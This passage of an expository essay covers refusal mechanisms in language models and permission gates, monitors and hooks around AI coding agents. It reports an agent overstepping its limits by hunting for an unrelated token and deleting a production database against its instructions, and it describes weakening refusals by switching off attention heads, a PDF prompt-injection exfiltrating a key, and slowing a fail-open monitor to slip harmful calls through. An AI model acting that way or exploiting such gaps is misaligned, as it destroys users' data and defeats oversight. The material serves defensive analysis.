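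To see why, Galeone and colleagues compared directions in the model's internal state. The state at each layer is a list of 2,304 numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern of changes to them. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they align:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

One direction in the model detected invented subjects, and another produced refusals. The cosine between them was 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That is more than the 0.02 expected by chance, but far too low for the two to be a single shared signal. Pushing the model along the first direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. Pushing it along a third direction, which also detected invented subjects perfectly, made the model refuse less.

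Galeone and colleagues also amplified a feature for unrecognised names up to fifty times, with no effect on refusals. This may not contradict Ferrando and colleagues' result, because the two groups changed different features. Galeone and colleagues' feature was in layer 22, while Ferrando and colleagues had found the best recognition features in the middle layers. Changing a feature so late in the network may have little effect on the reply.

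### Refusals that start when a model detects harm

For harmful requests, the model instead answers by default, and refuses only when something in the request triggers a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product alone, but it refused this request because mixing them produces a toxic gas.

Features for particular dangers, such as hidden backdoors in software, activate more general features for harmful requests, which activate features that lead to a refusal. The features for particular dangers are active mostly in text like that used in initial training, while the general ones are active mostly in chats. The researchers therefore suggest that Haiku learned about many separate dangers in initial training, and that later training connected them to refusing. The mechanism involves many features,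 since the researchers used 200 varied harmful prompts to find several dozen that consistently influenced refusals.

In this account, a refusal starts only if the model detects something harmful. Otherwise nothing in the chain opposes the request, and the model answers if it can. Lindsey and colleagues do not call answering the default here, but the wiring they describe implies that it is. A software gate that works this way is called default-allow.

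The arrangement is closer to a stop signal, which does nothing until an event triggers it, than to tonic inhibition, which is already present when a request arrives. Haiku's general "harmful request" features also resemble the subthalamic burst in that many different events can trigger the same broad response. The timing differs, because a model usually detects the harm before it writes its first word, and so prevents an answer rather than interrupting one.

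A toy formula, which does not come from any of these studies, puts the two kinds of refusal together. Let $K$ be how strongly the model recognises the subject and $H$ how strongly it detects harm, both between 0 and 1. The model refuses when

$$R = b - 2K + 3H$$

is above zero, where $b$ is the push towards refusing when it detects neither. Setting $b = 1$ makes refusal the default.

| Question | $K$ | $H$ | $R$ | Reply |
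|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, unknown name | 0 | 0 | 1 | Refusal |
| Harmless, famous name | 1 | 0 | −1 | Correct answer |
| Harmless, familiar name but missing fact | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | Made-up answer |
| Harmful, familiar subject | 1 | 1 | 2 | Refusal |
| Harmful, familiar subject, harm barely detected | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | Harmful answer |

The last row shows why refusing by default when the model lacks knowledge gives little protection against misuse. Dangerous requests often concern subjects the model knows well, and recognizing the subject turns off this default refusal. The model then answers unless the harm detector catches the danger. Refusing every request unless it is shown to be harmless would close this gap, but it would also block many ordinary requests.

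### A trigger and its amplifiers

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the components that make a language model refuse when it detects a sensitive subject. Frank tested with harmful requests and with topics that the Chinese government censors, and concentrated on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 1,152 attention heads.

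One head in the middle of Qwen3-8B attended to the sensitive word and seemed to start the refusal. Frank calls it a gate, though here the "gate" turns refusal on rather than holding an action back by default. Later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers, strengthened the signal. Switching off the gate head weakened five of the six later heads tested in Qwen3-8B, three of five in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and two of three in Gemma 2 2B. In nine other models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), Frank found candidate heads but did not test whether later heads depended on them, so only the first three models support the full pattern.

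Refusal does not depend on the gate head alone either. In a sample that human judges scored, Phi-4-mini normally refused all 33 harmful requests, and it refused 32 with its gate head switched off. With ten heads across several layers switched off, it refused only 8. The later components seem able to produce a refusal without the usual trigger. This loosely resembles the account of stopping in which the subthalamic nucleus acts first and arkypallidal cells complete the cancellation.

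Frank also found that Qwen3-8B refused nine of 120 prompts in 15 political categories. It refused all eight about Tiananmen but only one of the other 112. Refusal was the exception on these sensitive subjects and needed a specific trigger. The other replies were not necessarily candid, since a model can also evade a question or repeat propaganda.

### What the two kinds of refusal share

Refusals with opposite causes can use some of the same internal mechanisms. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested this with 213 sets of four questions. Each set contained one question that a model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and a similar answerable question for each. They tested three chat models and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

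For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the model's internal state on the answerable questions from its state on the refused ones, then averaged the differences to get a direction. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across the six models. This was a much closer match than Galeone and colleagues found between detecting an invented subject and refusing. The two kinds of refusal differed more clearly in later layers, so Son and colleagues propose that refusal is determined first and the reason for it afterward.

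They also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction halfway between the two. This figure adds nothing new, because it follows from the angle. If the cosine between two directions is $c$, each has a component of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

along the line halfway between them. A cosine of 0.70 gives 0.92, and even two perpendicular directions would give 0.71.

A more informative test used a classifier trained to recognise safety refusals, which also identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Knowledge refusals therefore seem to include much of what makes a safety refusal recognisable, but not the reverse.

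The choice of questions may partly explain the one-sided transfer. To keep each set similar, the researchers paired requests about a real, sensitive target with requests about a fictional one, on subjects such as personal data and cybersecurity. A request for a fictional person's phone number is unanswerable, but it may also look like an invasion of privacy. Some of the "knowledge" refusals may therefore have been partly safety refusals, which would make the two directions more alike.

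Even if the two kinds of refusal do share a direction, we can't tell from it whether a model refuses or answers by default. Each direction comes from subtracting one state from another, and the difference between the states for an unknown name and a known one could be the same whether the unknown name triggers a refusal or the known name removes one. A shared direction does make it plausible that both kinds of refusal feed into a common score, as in the toy formula.

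### A model that tries to answer by default

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller relative of the model that Frank studied, answers by default, the reverse of Haiku. Many earlier tests compared easy questions with questions about events after a model's training data ended, so a model that refused may have been responding to a recent date rather than to its own lack of knowledge. Kazei added obscure older questions whose answers were probably in the training data but which the model was likely to get wrong. One was who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. The answer is Rod Steiger, but the model confidently named someone else.

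| Kind of question | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Of the 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. It refused none of the questions about events before its knowledge cutoff, though it got more than half of them wrong. Nearly all the questions about later events mentioned a year, and most of the refusals began with a remark about the cutoff. Kazei concludes that the model tries to answer by default and refuses only when something, apparently the date, prompts it to.

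Kazei also searched 32,768 features for one that marked made-up answers and found none comparable to the features that marked refusals. This would be expected if a made-up answer is an ordinary attempt to answer when the model lacks the fact it needs. But the features captured only about half of the variation in the model's internal state, so the search could have missed such a marker.

The model's refusals were fairly shallow. Kazei changed its state at the start of each reply to push it towards refusing 30 questions that it had got wrong. Every reply then began with typical refusal words, but only 30% ended as refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Making it start with those words had about the same effect. The change in state controlled how the reply began, but the model often went back to its usual tendency to attempt an answer.

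An automated check of the 400 answers to questions marked as later than the cutoff flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise, and 43 as ambiguous. Qwen3-1.7B also graded its own replies, though a second AI grader with web access substantially agreed with it. A mistake in the answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, but it cannot change whether the model refused, so the absence of refusals on older questions is the most reliable evidence here.

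Other small models behaved differently on the same questions. Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B were about equally accurate, at 30–32%. But Llama refused 97.5% of the later questions that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen refused only about a third and Gemma fell in between. Kazei suspects that training after the initial stage sets the default. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had confidently answered wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google gave Gemma 2 some training examples that encouraged refusals, which may explain why it fell in between. If training sets the default, later training can also weaken it.

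Kazei groups Gemma 2 and Llama with Haiku as models that refuse by default. This is doubtful for Gemma 2, because it made up answers about most of the invented subjects in Galeone and colleagues' test. The grouping of Llama is based on its high refusal rate, but a model that answers by default could refuse just as often if its refusal trigger were very sensitive.

### Why guessing rates do not reveal the circuit

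A model's guessing rate is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to refusals, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. On Kazei's questions about events after the cutoff, the rate was 63% for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.5% for Llama 3.2 3B.

This is a large difference in behaviour, but it does not show what causes it. A model that guesses on half the questions it fails might decline by default, as Anthropic's summary of the Haiku study described Claude doing, and lift that default too readily. Or it might answer by default and recognise when it doesn't know the answer only half the time. Models that reason at length before replying also have more opportunities to decide against an answer, and a test of the final reply cannot distinguish such a decision from a default of declining.

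A model can have a clear internal signal that a subject is unfamiliar and still never refuse to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models from four families on real and invented Polish people and places. In every family, a classifier could tell real subjects from invented ones using the model's internal state. But when Brzezinka examined the replies of the largest model in each family, only Gemma-4-12B ever refused, while the other three gave no refusals in 1,600 answers each. Gemma refused in 52–64% of its answers about real people but only 3% of those about real cities, so its refusals depended on the type of subject as well as on familiarity.

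Brzezinka then adjusted the familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B by degrees on questions about athletes. Reducing the signal for well-known athletes steadily raised the refusal rate from its normal 24% to 100%. Increasing it for obscure or invented athletes lowered the rate from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies. Random changes of the same size never produced a refusal and often produced gibberish. This is good evidence that familiarity can control refusal by degrees, at least in one model and on one subject. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the signal this way, because the changes applied throughout the reply.

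Adjusting familiarity still does not identify the default. In the toy formula, a harmless question to a model that refuses by default gives $R = 1 - 2K$. Now take a model that answers by default and refuses when it detects unfamiliarity, $U$, with $R = -1 + 2U$. If $U = 1 - K$, the two formulas are the same:

$$-1 + 2(1-K) = 1 - 2K$$

Both models would refuse the same questions, guess at the same rate and respond in the same way to changes in familiarity. They would differ only if the detector stopped working. The first model would then have $R = 1$ without its recognition signal and refuse everything, while the second would have $R = -1$ without its unfamiliarity signal and answer everything.

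To tell the two defaults apart, researchers have to find out what pushes a model towards refusing when neither signal is present. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a direct connection from the chat format to the "can't answer" features that does this. Kazei's evidence for the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B is less direct, because it comes from the pattern of refusals and a search for features rather than from tracing the model's internal connections.

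## Permission gates around AI agents

A permission gate's default is easier to find than a language model's, because someone wrote it into the software. A model's default emerges from training, and two models with opposite defaults can refuse exactly the same questions. The choice of a gate's default matters a great deal for actions that the gate can't assess, but less than it seems for actions that it can.

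### Two principles from 1975

Engineers worked out the main rules for permission gates long before AI agents existed. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed several design principles, including "fail-safe defaults" and "complete mediation". Under fail-safe defaults, a request goes ahead only if some rule grants it. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object.

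One reason to base access on a list of permissions rather than a list of prohibitions is that omissions are easier to notice. If an engineer leaves a harmless action off a list of permissions, the gate blocks something a user wants, and the user complains. A dangerous action left off a list of prohibitions gets through the gate, perhaps unnoticed until it does damage.

Complete mediation, which means checking every request, is necessary because a gate's default applies only to requests that reach it. Some of a monkey's eye movements happen without the usual pause in neuronal firing in the substantia nigra pars reticulata (SNr). Similarly, a strict check on an agent's email tool achieves little if the agent can also send email by writing and running a short program.

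### From proposal to execution

The design in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, in which a model proposes an action, a checker decides and an adapter executes, follows both principles. Its worked example is a research assistant whose complete list of actions includes retrieving documents, reading them, summarising them, writing to memory, sending email and declassifying data. For each proposal, the checker computes

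$$\sigma(\text{action},\ \text{parameters},\ \text{context}) \in \{\text{allow},\ \text{deny}\}$$

The context includes the user's identity, the current session and labels that mark data as untrusted, internal or confidential.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a PDF, telling the assistant to email the attacker a private key from the user's computer. The model reads the PDF and follows the instruction, proposing an email with the subject "Summary" and the key in the body.

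Sending email is on the list, so the checker applies the rules for email. One rule forbids confidential data in the body unless someone has explicitly declassified it. The key is labeled confidential and nobody has declassified it, so the checker returns "deny". The adapter, which turns approved proposals into calls to the mail server, does nothing, and a log records the denial and the labels that caused it. The attacker's wording makes no difference because the checker only applies fixed rules to the proposal.

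The attack should have failed sooner, because another rule in the example denies any attempt to read confidential data without the user's confirmation when the latest input is untrusted. If the model had proposed deleting a database, the checker would have refused without consulting any rules, because that action is not on the list.

Training the model can make attacks succeed less often, but the paper argues that it cannot provide the same guarantee. Instructions and documents reach the model in a single stream of text, so an attacker can imitate whatever marks an instruction as genuine. Databases had a similar weakness and would run commands that attackers typed into a web form, until programmers started sending commands and data separately.

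The gate blocks some harmless actions along with harmful ones, and the paper gives targets for limiting the disruption but no measurements. The gate should block fewer than 5% of harmless actions, reduce task success by less than 10% and typically take under 50 milliseconds. It also depends on correct labels, and the paper does not claim that the gate can remove every secret from free-form text.

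According to the paper, a finite list need not be too restrictive, because it can grow to cover any legitimate use except "unbounded, free-form execution". But a coding agent's most useful tool is the shell, which runs almost any command the agent types. Putting "run a shell command" on the list would allow nearly everything. A gate for a coding agent therefore has to determine what each command would do, which is much harder than looking up its name.

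### Masking and shielding

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, have restricted actions in similar ways. Action masking removes some actions before the agent chooses, for example by giving illegal chess moves a probability of zero. Shielding checks the action the agent has chosen, often with a model of what would happen next, and blocks or replaces it if it could break a safety rule. In the research assistant, leaving database deletion off the list works like a mask, and the rules for email work like a simple shield.

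Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tests a learned gate that looks ahead. The title refers to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's idea that AI should relate to people as a mother relates to her child. Balogh's simulated agent can earn reward from its own task or bring water to thirsty people. The gate gives each action a score

$$g = 1 - C$$

where $C$ is the smallest amount of harm that the agent can guarantee not to exceed after taking that action. Poisoning someone counts as 1 and failing to bring water in time counts as 0.8. The gate removes every action that scores below 0.5, and the agent picks whichever remaining action it values most.

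In one situation, someone has asked for water, the only water is poisoned, and two steps remain before the request expires. The gate permits the agent only to replace the poisoned water with clean water, which scores 1 because the agent can then serve the request on the next step. Giving the poisoned water scores 0. Continuing with its own task scores 0.2 because this does no immediate harm but leaves the agent too little time to help safely.

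With this lookahead, the gate made the same decisions as a shield that also considered the future, and the agents caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. Without the lookahead, the agents sometimes failed people they could have helped. A permission gate that checks each tool call separately has the same weakness, because a call that is harmless in itself can still rule out every safe next step.

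Removing an action is also safer than discounting it. Suppose the agent values its own task at 10 and replacing the water at 1. If the gate multiplied these values by the scores, the task would be worth $10 \times 0.2 = 2$ and the replacement $1 \times 1 = 1$, so the agent would neglect the thirsty person. Balogh proves that a large enough reward can always outweigh a multiplying gate, whereas no reward can restore an action that the gate has removed. Late selection in the basal ganglia raised the same worry, that a strong signal from elsewhere might override the inhibition.

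When an action's outcome is unknown to the agent, the gate treats it as the worst case, which is a default-deny rule. But if every action scores below 0.5, the gate permits the one with the highest score, so it never blocks every action. This is reasonable when doing nothing would also hurt someone. It would be a poor rule for a gate on bank transfers, which can refuse them all.

The guarantees apply to a very small world. Balogh describes every situation and action in the water experiment with 27 categories and supplies the definition of harm in advance. A coding agent's shell has no such list of categories.

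### Permission modes in coding agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users choose among several gates, called permission modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes what each mode allows without asking the user. The main modes are as follows.

| Mode | Goes ahead without review | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user approves or refuses |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands in the project | The user approves or refuses |
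| Auto | Reading, and most edits in the project | A second model allows or blocks |
| Don't ask | Reading, and tools the user approved in advance | Blocked |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions still need approval, such as deleting the home folder |

"Don't ask" is the clearest default-deny mode, and Anthropic recommends it for automated jobs where nobody is available to answer. Bypass mode allows actions by default, with a short list of exceptions.

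Until 2026, Claude Code started in manual mode, which asked for approval of every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would replace manual mode as the default on most plans, partly because users were approving 97% of requests, often apparently by reflex. By late November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

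In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second model, the classifier, compares an action with a list of things to block, such as mass deletion or sending data to outside services, and then with a narrow list of exceptions. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" of a project does not authorise deleting the copies on a shared server.

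The user's permission also has to be specific. A force push overwrites the history of a shared project, and the classifier normally blocks it. Anthropic says that telling the agent "you can force-push" does not lift the block. The user has to name the branch, and the approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval. This closely resembles selective release in the basal ganglia, where one target is released while the others stay inhibited.

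OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, depends more on a sandbox, a boundary that the computer's operating system enforces around the agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the standard sandbox lets Codex change files in the current project but gives its commands no network access. Codex can run an unfamiliar command without asking inside the sandbox, which limits the damage the command can do. Codex has to request approval to go outside the sandbox.

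The user normally answers an agent's requests to cross its sandbox boundary. In OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) introduced a separate AI reviewer that can answer instead. The paper calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox does not expand and the reviewer sees only these requests.

The two designs therefore apply their default-deny rules differently. Codex restricts what a command can reach, while Claude Code's auto mode mainly checks what a command would do. Claude Code users can combine both approaches by adding a sandbox. Neither product sends every action to its AI reviewer, which would be slow and expensive. They achieve something like complete mediation by giving routine actions a quick, fixed check and sending the rest to the reviewer.

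OpenAI also uses a rule with three outcomes for its own staff. The rule allows Codex to contact expected websites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A gate with only two outcomes would have to either allow or block the unfamiliar sites.

### Access to stronger models by application

Anthropic also gates access to the models themselves. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model for organisations that need its abilities in those fields, and only vetted organisations can use it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 but "with the safeguards lifted in some areas".

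Organisations cannot use Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic approves them, which is default-deny applied to users. Each approval covers many future requests, but Anthropic bases it on who the organisation is and what it says it will do. That evidence cannot show whether a particular request will be harmful. Checking each request would still require a gate on individual actions.

### When the default makes a difference

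"Allow unless flagged" sounds laxer than "deny unless cleared". If one classifier scores every action against one threshold, however, they are the same rule. Let $r$ be the risk score of an action and $t$ the threshold. The default-allow gate blocks an action if

$$r > t$$

and the default-deny gate allows it if

$$r \le t$$

Every score is either above $t$ or not, so the two gates block the same actions. With a threshold of $t = 0.3$, both gates allow an action that scores 0.2 and block one that scores 0.4.

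The classifier's caution matters far more than the default. Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. In the early tests that Anthropic reported, a fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With the same default, adding a slower second stage to reconsider whatever the first had flagged reduced the share of ordinary actions stopped to 0.4% but raised the share of overstepping actions missed to 17%.

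The gate's default matters when it cannot score an action. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions and the gate can score 9,800 of them. Nobody foresaw the other 200, and 20 of those are harmful.

| Gate | Harmful unforeseen actions allowed | Harmless unforeseen actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default-allow | 20 | 0 |
| Default-deny | 0 | 180 |

The gates treat the 9,800 scored actions identically. If allowing a harmful action costs $H$ and blocking a harmless one costs $B$, default-deny is better when

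$$20H > 180B$$

or when a harmful action is more than nine times as costly as a wrongly blocked one. Deleting a company's database easily meets this condition if the alternative is a minute's delay. But if only one of the 200 actions were harmful, it would have to be 199 times as costly.

This argument assumes that the gate can detect actions its designers did not foresee. A fixed list does this automatically, because an unforeseen action is not on the list. A learned classifier usually scores every action, even those unlike anything in its training data. If it gave low risk scores to 12 of the 20 harmful actions, all 12 would go ahead however its designers described the rule. Labeling such a gate default-deny adds protection only if something also detects unreliable scores.

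In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic has the classifier block some actions when information is missing, but not others. If the agent tries to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the classifier can't determine the variable's value, it blocks the deletion. The agent can try again with the folder's actual name. If the agent sends files to an online code repository and the classifier can't determine whether the repository is public, it doesn't block the action for that reason alone, but judges the content by its other rules.

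Both choices are sensible. Writing out a folder's name takes almost no effort, whereas blocking every upload to a repository of unknown status could interrupt a lot of ordinary work. But labelling the whole product default-allow or default-deny would obscure how it behaves in the cases where the label matters.

The default also matters when the gate does not run. A harness that executes tool calls unless it receives an objection will let the call through, while one that requires an explicit "allow" will keep it blocked. Neither default helps if the agent can reach its target by a route with no gate, or if it already has permission to do far more than its task requires.

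### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, temporarily lost its main database this way. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published while the data still seemed lost.

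PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when its login details failed to match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an API token, a secret string that a program sends with a request to prove it has access, and found one in an unrelated file.

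Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also let its holder delete volumes, including the one that held the live database. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored with the volume.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which agrees on the main sequence of events. The token had access to everything in the account, and Railway's system treated the agent's request like any other with a valid token. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the backups had only appeared unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups.

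The two accounts disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that already existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but admits that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. None of the listed tokens is restricted to a single operation, such as changing domains, so Crane seems to be right about operations. But a token for only the staging environment might have protected the live database.

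The host's gate was formally default-deny, since a request without a valid token would have failed. It also checked the request that deleted the volume. But the token worked much like what Saltzer and Schroeder call a capability, an unforgeable ticket that the system accepts as proof of access from whoever presents it. The check therefore established only that the agent had a valid token, not that anyone wanted the volume deleted.

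A stricter rule for unforeseen actions would not have helped, because deleting a volume was a foreseen action with its own command. The permission violated the principle of least privilege because it was created for a minor job but also allowed a catastrophic one, which is equivalent to a release signal meant for one channel opening all of them.

The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. After the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken and explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model can write a plausible explanation without access to the real cause, so the agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The deletion is much better evidence that instructions in a prompt do not work as a gate.

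A gate on the agent's side might have stopped the request. Codex's standard sandbox would have required approval for network access. Anthropic says auto mode's classifier should block a very similar case, in which an agent fails to log in and starts searching for other tokens. It is uncertain whether the classifier would have blocked this request, given how many real cases of overstepping it missed in early tests.

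Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that someone deleted in its dashboard, but it erased the volume immediately when a program sent the request directly. It then extended the delay to programs' requests (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The gate still accepts these requests, but a person has two days after release to reverse them. Railway also blocked AI agents from running one command that deletes files from a volume.

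The delay is a useful addition because it doesn't require the gate to detect a bad request. It has no close equivalent in the basal ganglia, where a stop signal has to arrive within a fraction of a second and cannot undo a completed movement. But the delay works only for actions that someone can postpone or reverse. For example, nobody can undo the leak of a private key once the attacker has read the email containing it.

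### What the neural circuit does differently

The basal ganglia learn what to release, since experience changes an action's salience. The research assistant's fixed checker does not learn, so an attacker cannot change what it allows through repeated attempts, but an engineer has to write a rule for every new need. Auto mode falls between the two, since its classifier is a trained model that follows written rules.

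Users also loosen these gates with experience, much as reward makes an action easier to release. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without review, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which comes close to allowing everything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it runs. Otherwise, a permission granted for convenience would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier, much as Crane's token did at Railway.

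Inhibition in the basal ganglia is also graded, so a movement can be partly released, whereas a tool call either runs or doesn't. A sandbox still allows something like partial release, because a command can run in full while its effects stay inside the project. This seems safer than the partial release in the foraging robot, where weak commands from losing actions interfered with the winning one.

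The brain's channels also affect one another, so releasing one movement can strengthen the inhibition of others. Most permission checks evaluate each call separately. The research assistant's rule about untrusted input is an exception, because reading an outside document makes the gate stricter about confidential data. That rule deliberately links two particular actions, whereas in the selection model every action competes with every other.

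A blocked agent usually tries another way to finish its task. In Claude Code, it does so after receiving the classifier's reason for the block. A mistaken block therefore does little harm, since the agent often finds a safe alternative, but an agent pursuing a harmful result also gets another attempt. For this reason, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The basal ganglia model has no such limit, so an action that loses the competition can keep competing as long as something drives it.

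## What happens when the gate itself breaks down

The limits on repeated denials in Claude Code and Codex work only while a reviewer is able to deny something. But reviewers crash, time out and lose their connections. Some agents then stop until the reviewer is back, while others carry on as if it had approved the action. The makers' documentation describes both behaviours, sometimes for the same product.

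### Holds that need power and holds that don't

A railway air brake takes effect when something breaks. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and each car carries its own tank of stored air. While the pressure in the pipe is high, the brakes stay off. If a coupling comes apart, the pressure falls, and a valve on each car sends air from the tank to the brakes without anyone having to notice the break or send a command.

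Many nuclear reactors use gravity in a similar way. While the reactor runs, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods drop in and absorb neutrons, which stops the chain reaction.

These holds are passive against the failures their designers had in mind, but the same equipment can be active against a different failure. In 2013 an oil train parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic was held partly by its locomotives' air brakes. After firefighters shut down the only running engine, no compressor replaced the air that leaked out, and the brakes slowly weakened. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, which need no air. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

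By this measure, the basal ganglia's hold is active, because nothing like a spring or gravity restrains movement if the output neurons stop firing. Even then, unwanted movement does not always follow, as the surgical lesions showed. The arrangement may be tolerable because thousands of neurons share the work and seldom all fail at once, whereas an AI agent's monitor may be a single program.

AI safeguards differ in what has to keep working for an action to stay blocked.

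| Safeguard | What the hold depends on | If that part fails |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor that can object | The monitor detecting the action and replying in time | The action goes ahead |
| A required approval | The harness waiting for an approval | The action may go ahead, but losing the approver alone keeps it blocked |
| A sandbox | The operating system's limits | The action may reach outside, but losing the reviewer leaves the limits in place |
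| A refusal trained into the model | The parts of the network that produce it | The model may answer |

A required approval is the closest of these to the air brake. For example, Anthropic says that when Claude Code runs in manual mode with nobody there to answer its requests, it denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program has approved it.

A trained refusal runs on the same power as the rest of the model, so a power cut stops the model from answering anything. But anyone who can change the model's weights can weaken the refusal and leave the rest of the model working. Frank weakened refusals in Phi-4-mini in a similar way, by switching off ten attention heads.

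Whether a model refuses too much or too little when its gate fails also depends on which signal is lost. Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably refuse more questions if it stopped recognising names, whereas a failure to detect harm would probably lead it to answer harmful ones.

### A monitor with one second to reply

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, has built-in protection against instructions that attackers hide in text. Organisations can add an outside monitor. According to Microsoft's documentation for this feature, which is in preview, the agent sends the monitor each tool call it is considering, and the monitor returns a decision to allow or block it. If no decision arrives within one second, the agent "assumes approval", as Microsoft's announcement puts it, and runs the tool. By default, the tool also runs if the monitor returns an error, though an administrator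 can choose to block it instead.

During set-up, an administrator cannot save the settings if the monitor's login is misconfigured, so a monitor that is broken from the start gets noticed. But one that breaks later stops blocking anything.

Failing open is not an absurd choice here. The monitor adds to other protections, and if it failed closed, an outage at an outside security company could stop every agent that an organisation runs. How much extra risk this brings depends on when the monitor fails. Let $a$ be the share of harmful calls on which it replies in time, and $d$ the share it catches when it does reply. A fail-open gate lets through

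$$1 - ad$$

of the harmful calls, and a fail-closed gate lets through

$$a(1-d)$$

The two gates differ by $1-a$, the share of harmful calls on which the monitor fails to reply. With $a = 0.99$ and $d = 0.95$, the fail-open gate lets through 5.95% of harmful calls and the fail-closed gate 4.95%. With either gate, most of the harmful calls that get through are ones the monitor wrongly approves. Failing closed would also block about 1% of harmless calls.

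This changes if harmful calls are more likely than others to cause a timeout. If the monitor replied in time to only half of the harmful calls, the fail-open gate would let through 52.5% of them and the fail-closed gate 2.5%. Copilot Studio's monitor receives the outputs of earlier tools, which can include text that an attacker wrote. An attacker who could make that text slow to process could get a harmful call through a fail-open gate without fooling the monitor, even if timeouts were rare on average.

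### Guard scripts that let calls through when they crash

Users of coding agents can write their own gates as hooks, which are scripts that the agent's software runs at set moments, such as just before a tool call. According to Anthropic's reference for Claude Code, a script can block the call by returning the number 2, called an exit code, when it finishes. If it returns 0, it blocks the call only if it also prints a decision to block. By default, any other code counts as an error, and the call usually continues.

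Programs conventionally return 1 when they fail, so a guard script that crashes usually lets through the call it should have checked. The same happens if the script times out or never runs because its file path is mistyped.

The call still has to pass Claude Code's normal permission checks. In manual mode the user may be able to refuse it, but in bypass mode almost nothing else will block it. A broken hook is therefore most dangerous for users who turned off the other checks because they trusted the hook.

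Users can make a hook fail closed by setting its `onFailure` option to "block". Anthropic describes an easy test in which the user leaves the hook's script missing and asks Claude to run a harmless command that lists files. If the setting works, Claude Code refuses to run the command.

Without that setting, the result can depend on what other software is installed. On Windows, if Claude Code can't find Git Bash, a program for running commands, some hooks block the call when they fail. If the user later installs Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, the same hooks let the call continue, so the gate changes from fail-closed to fail-open.

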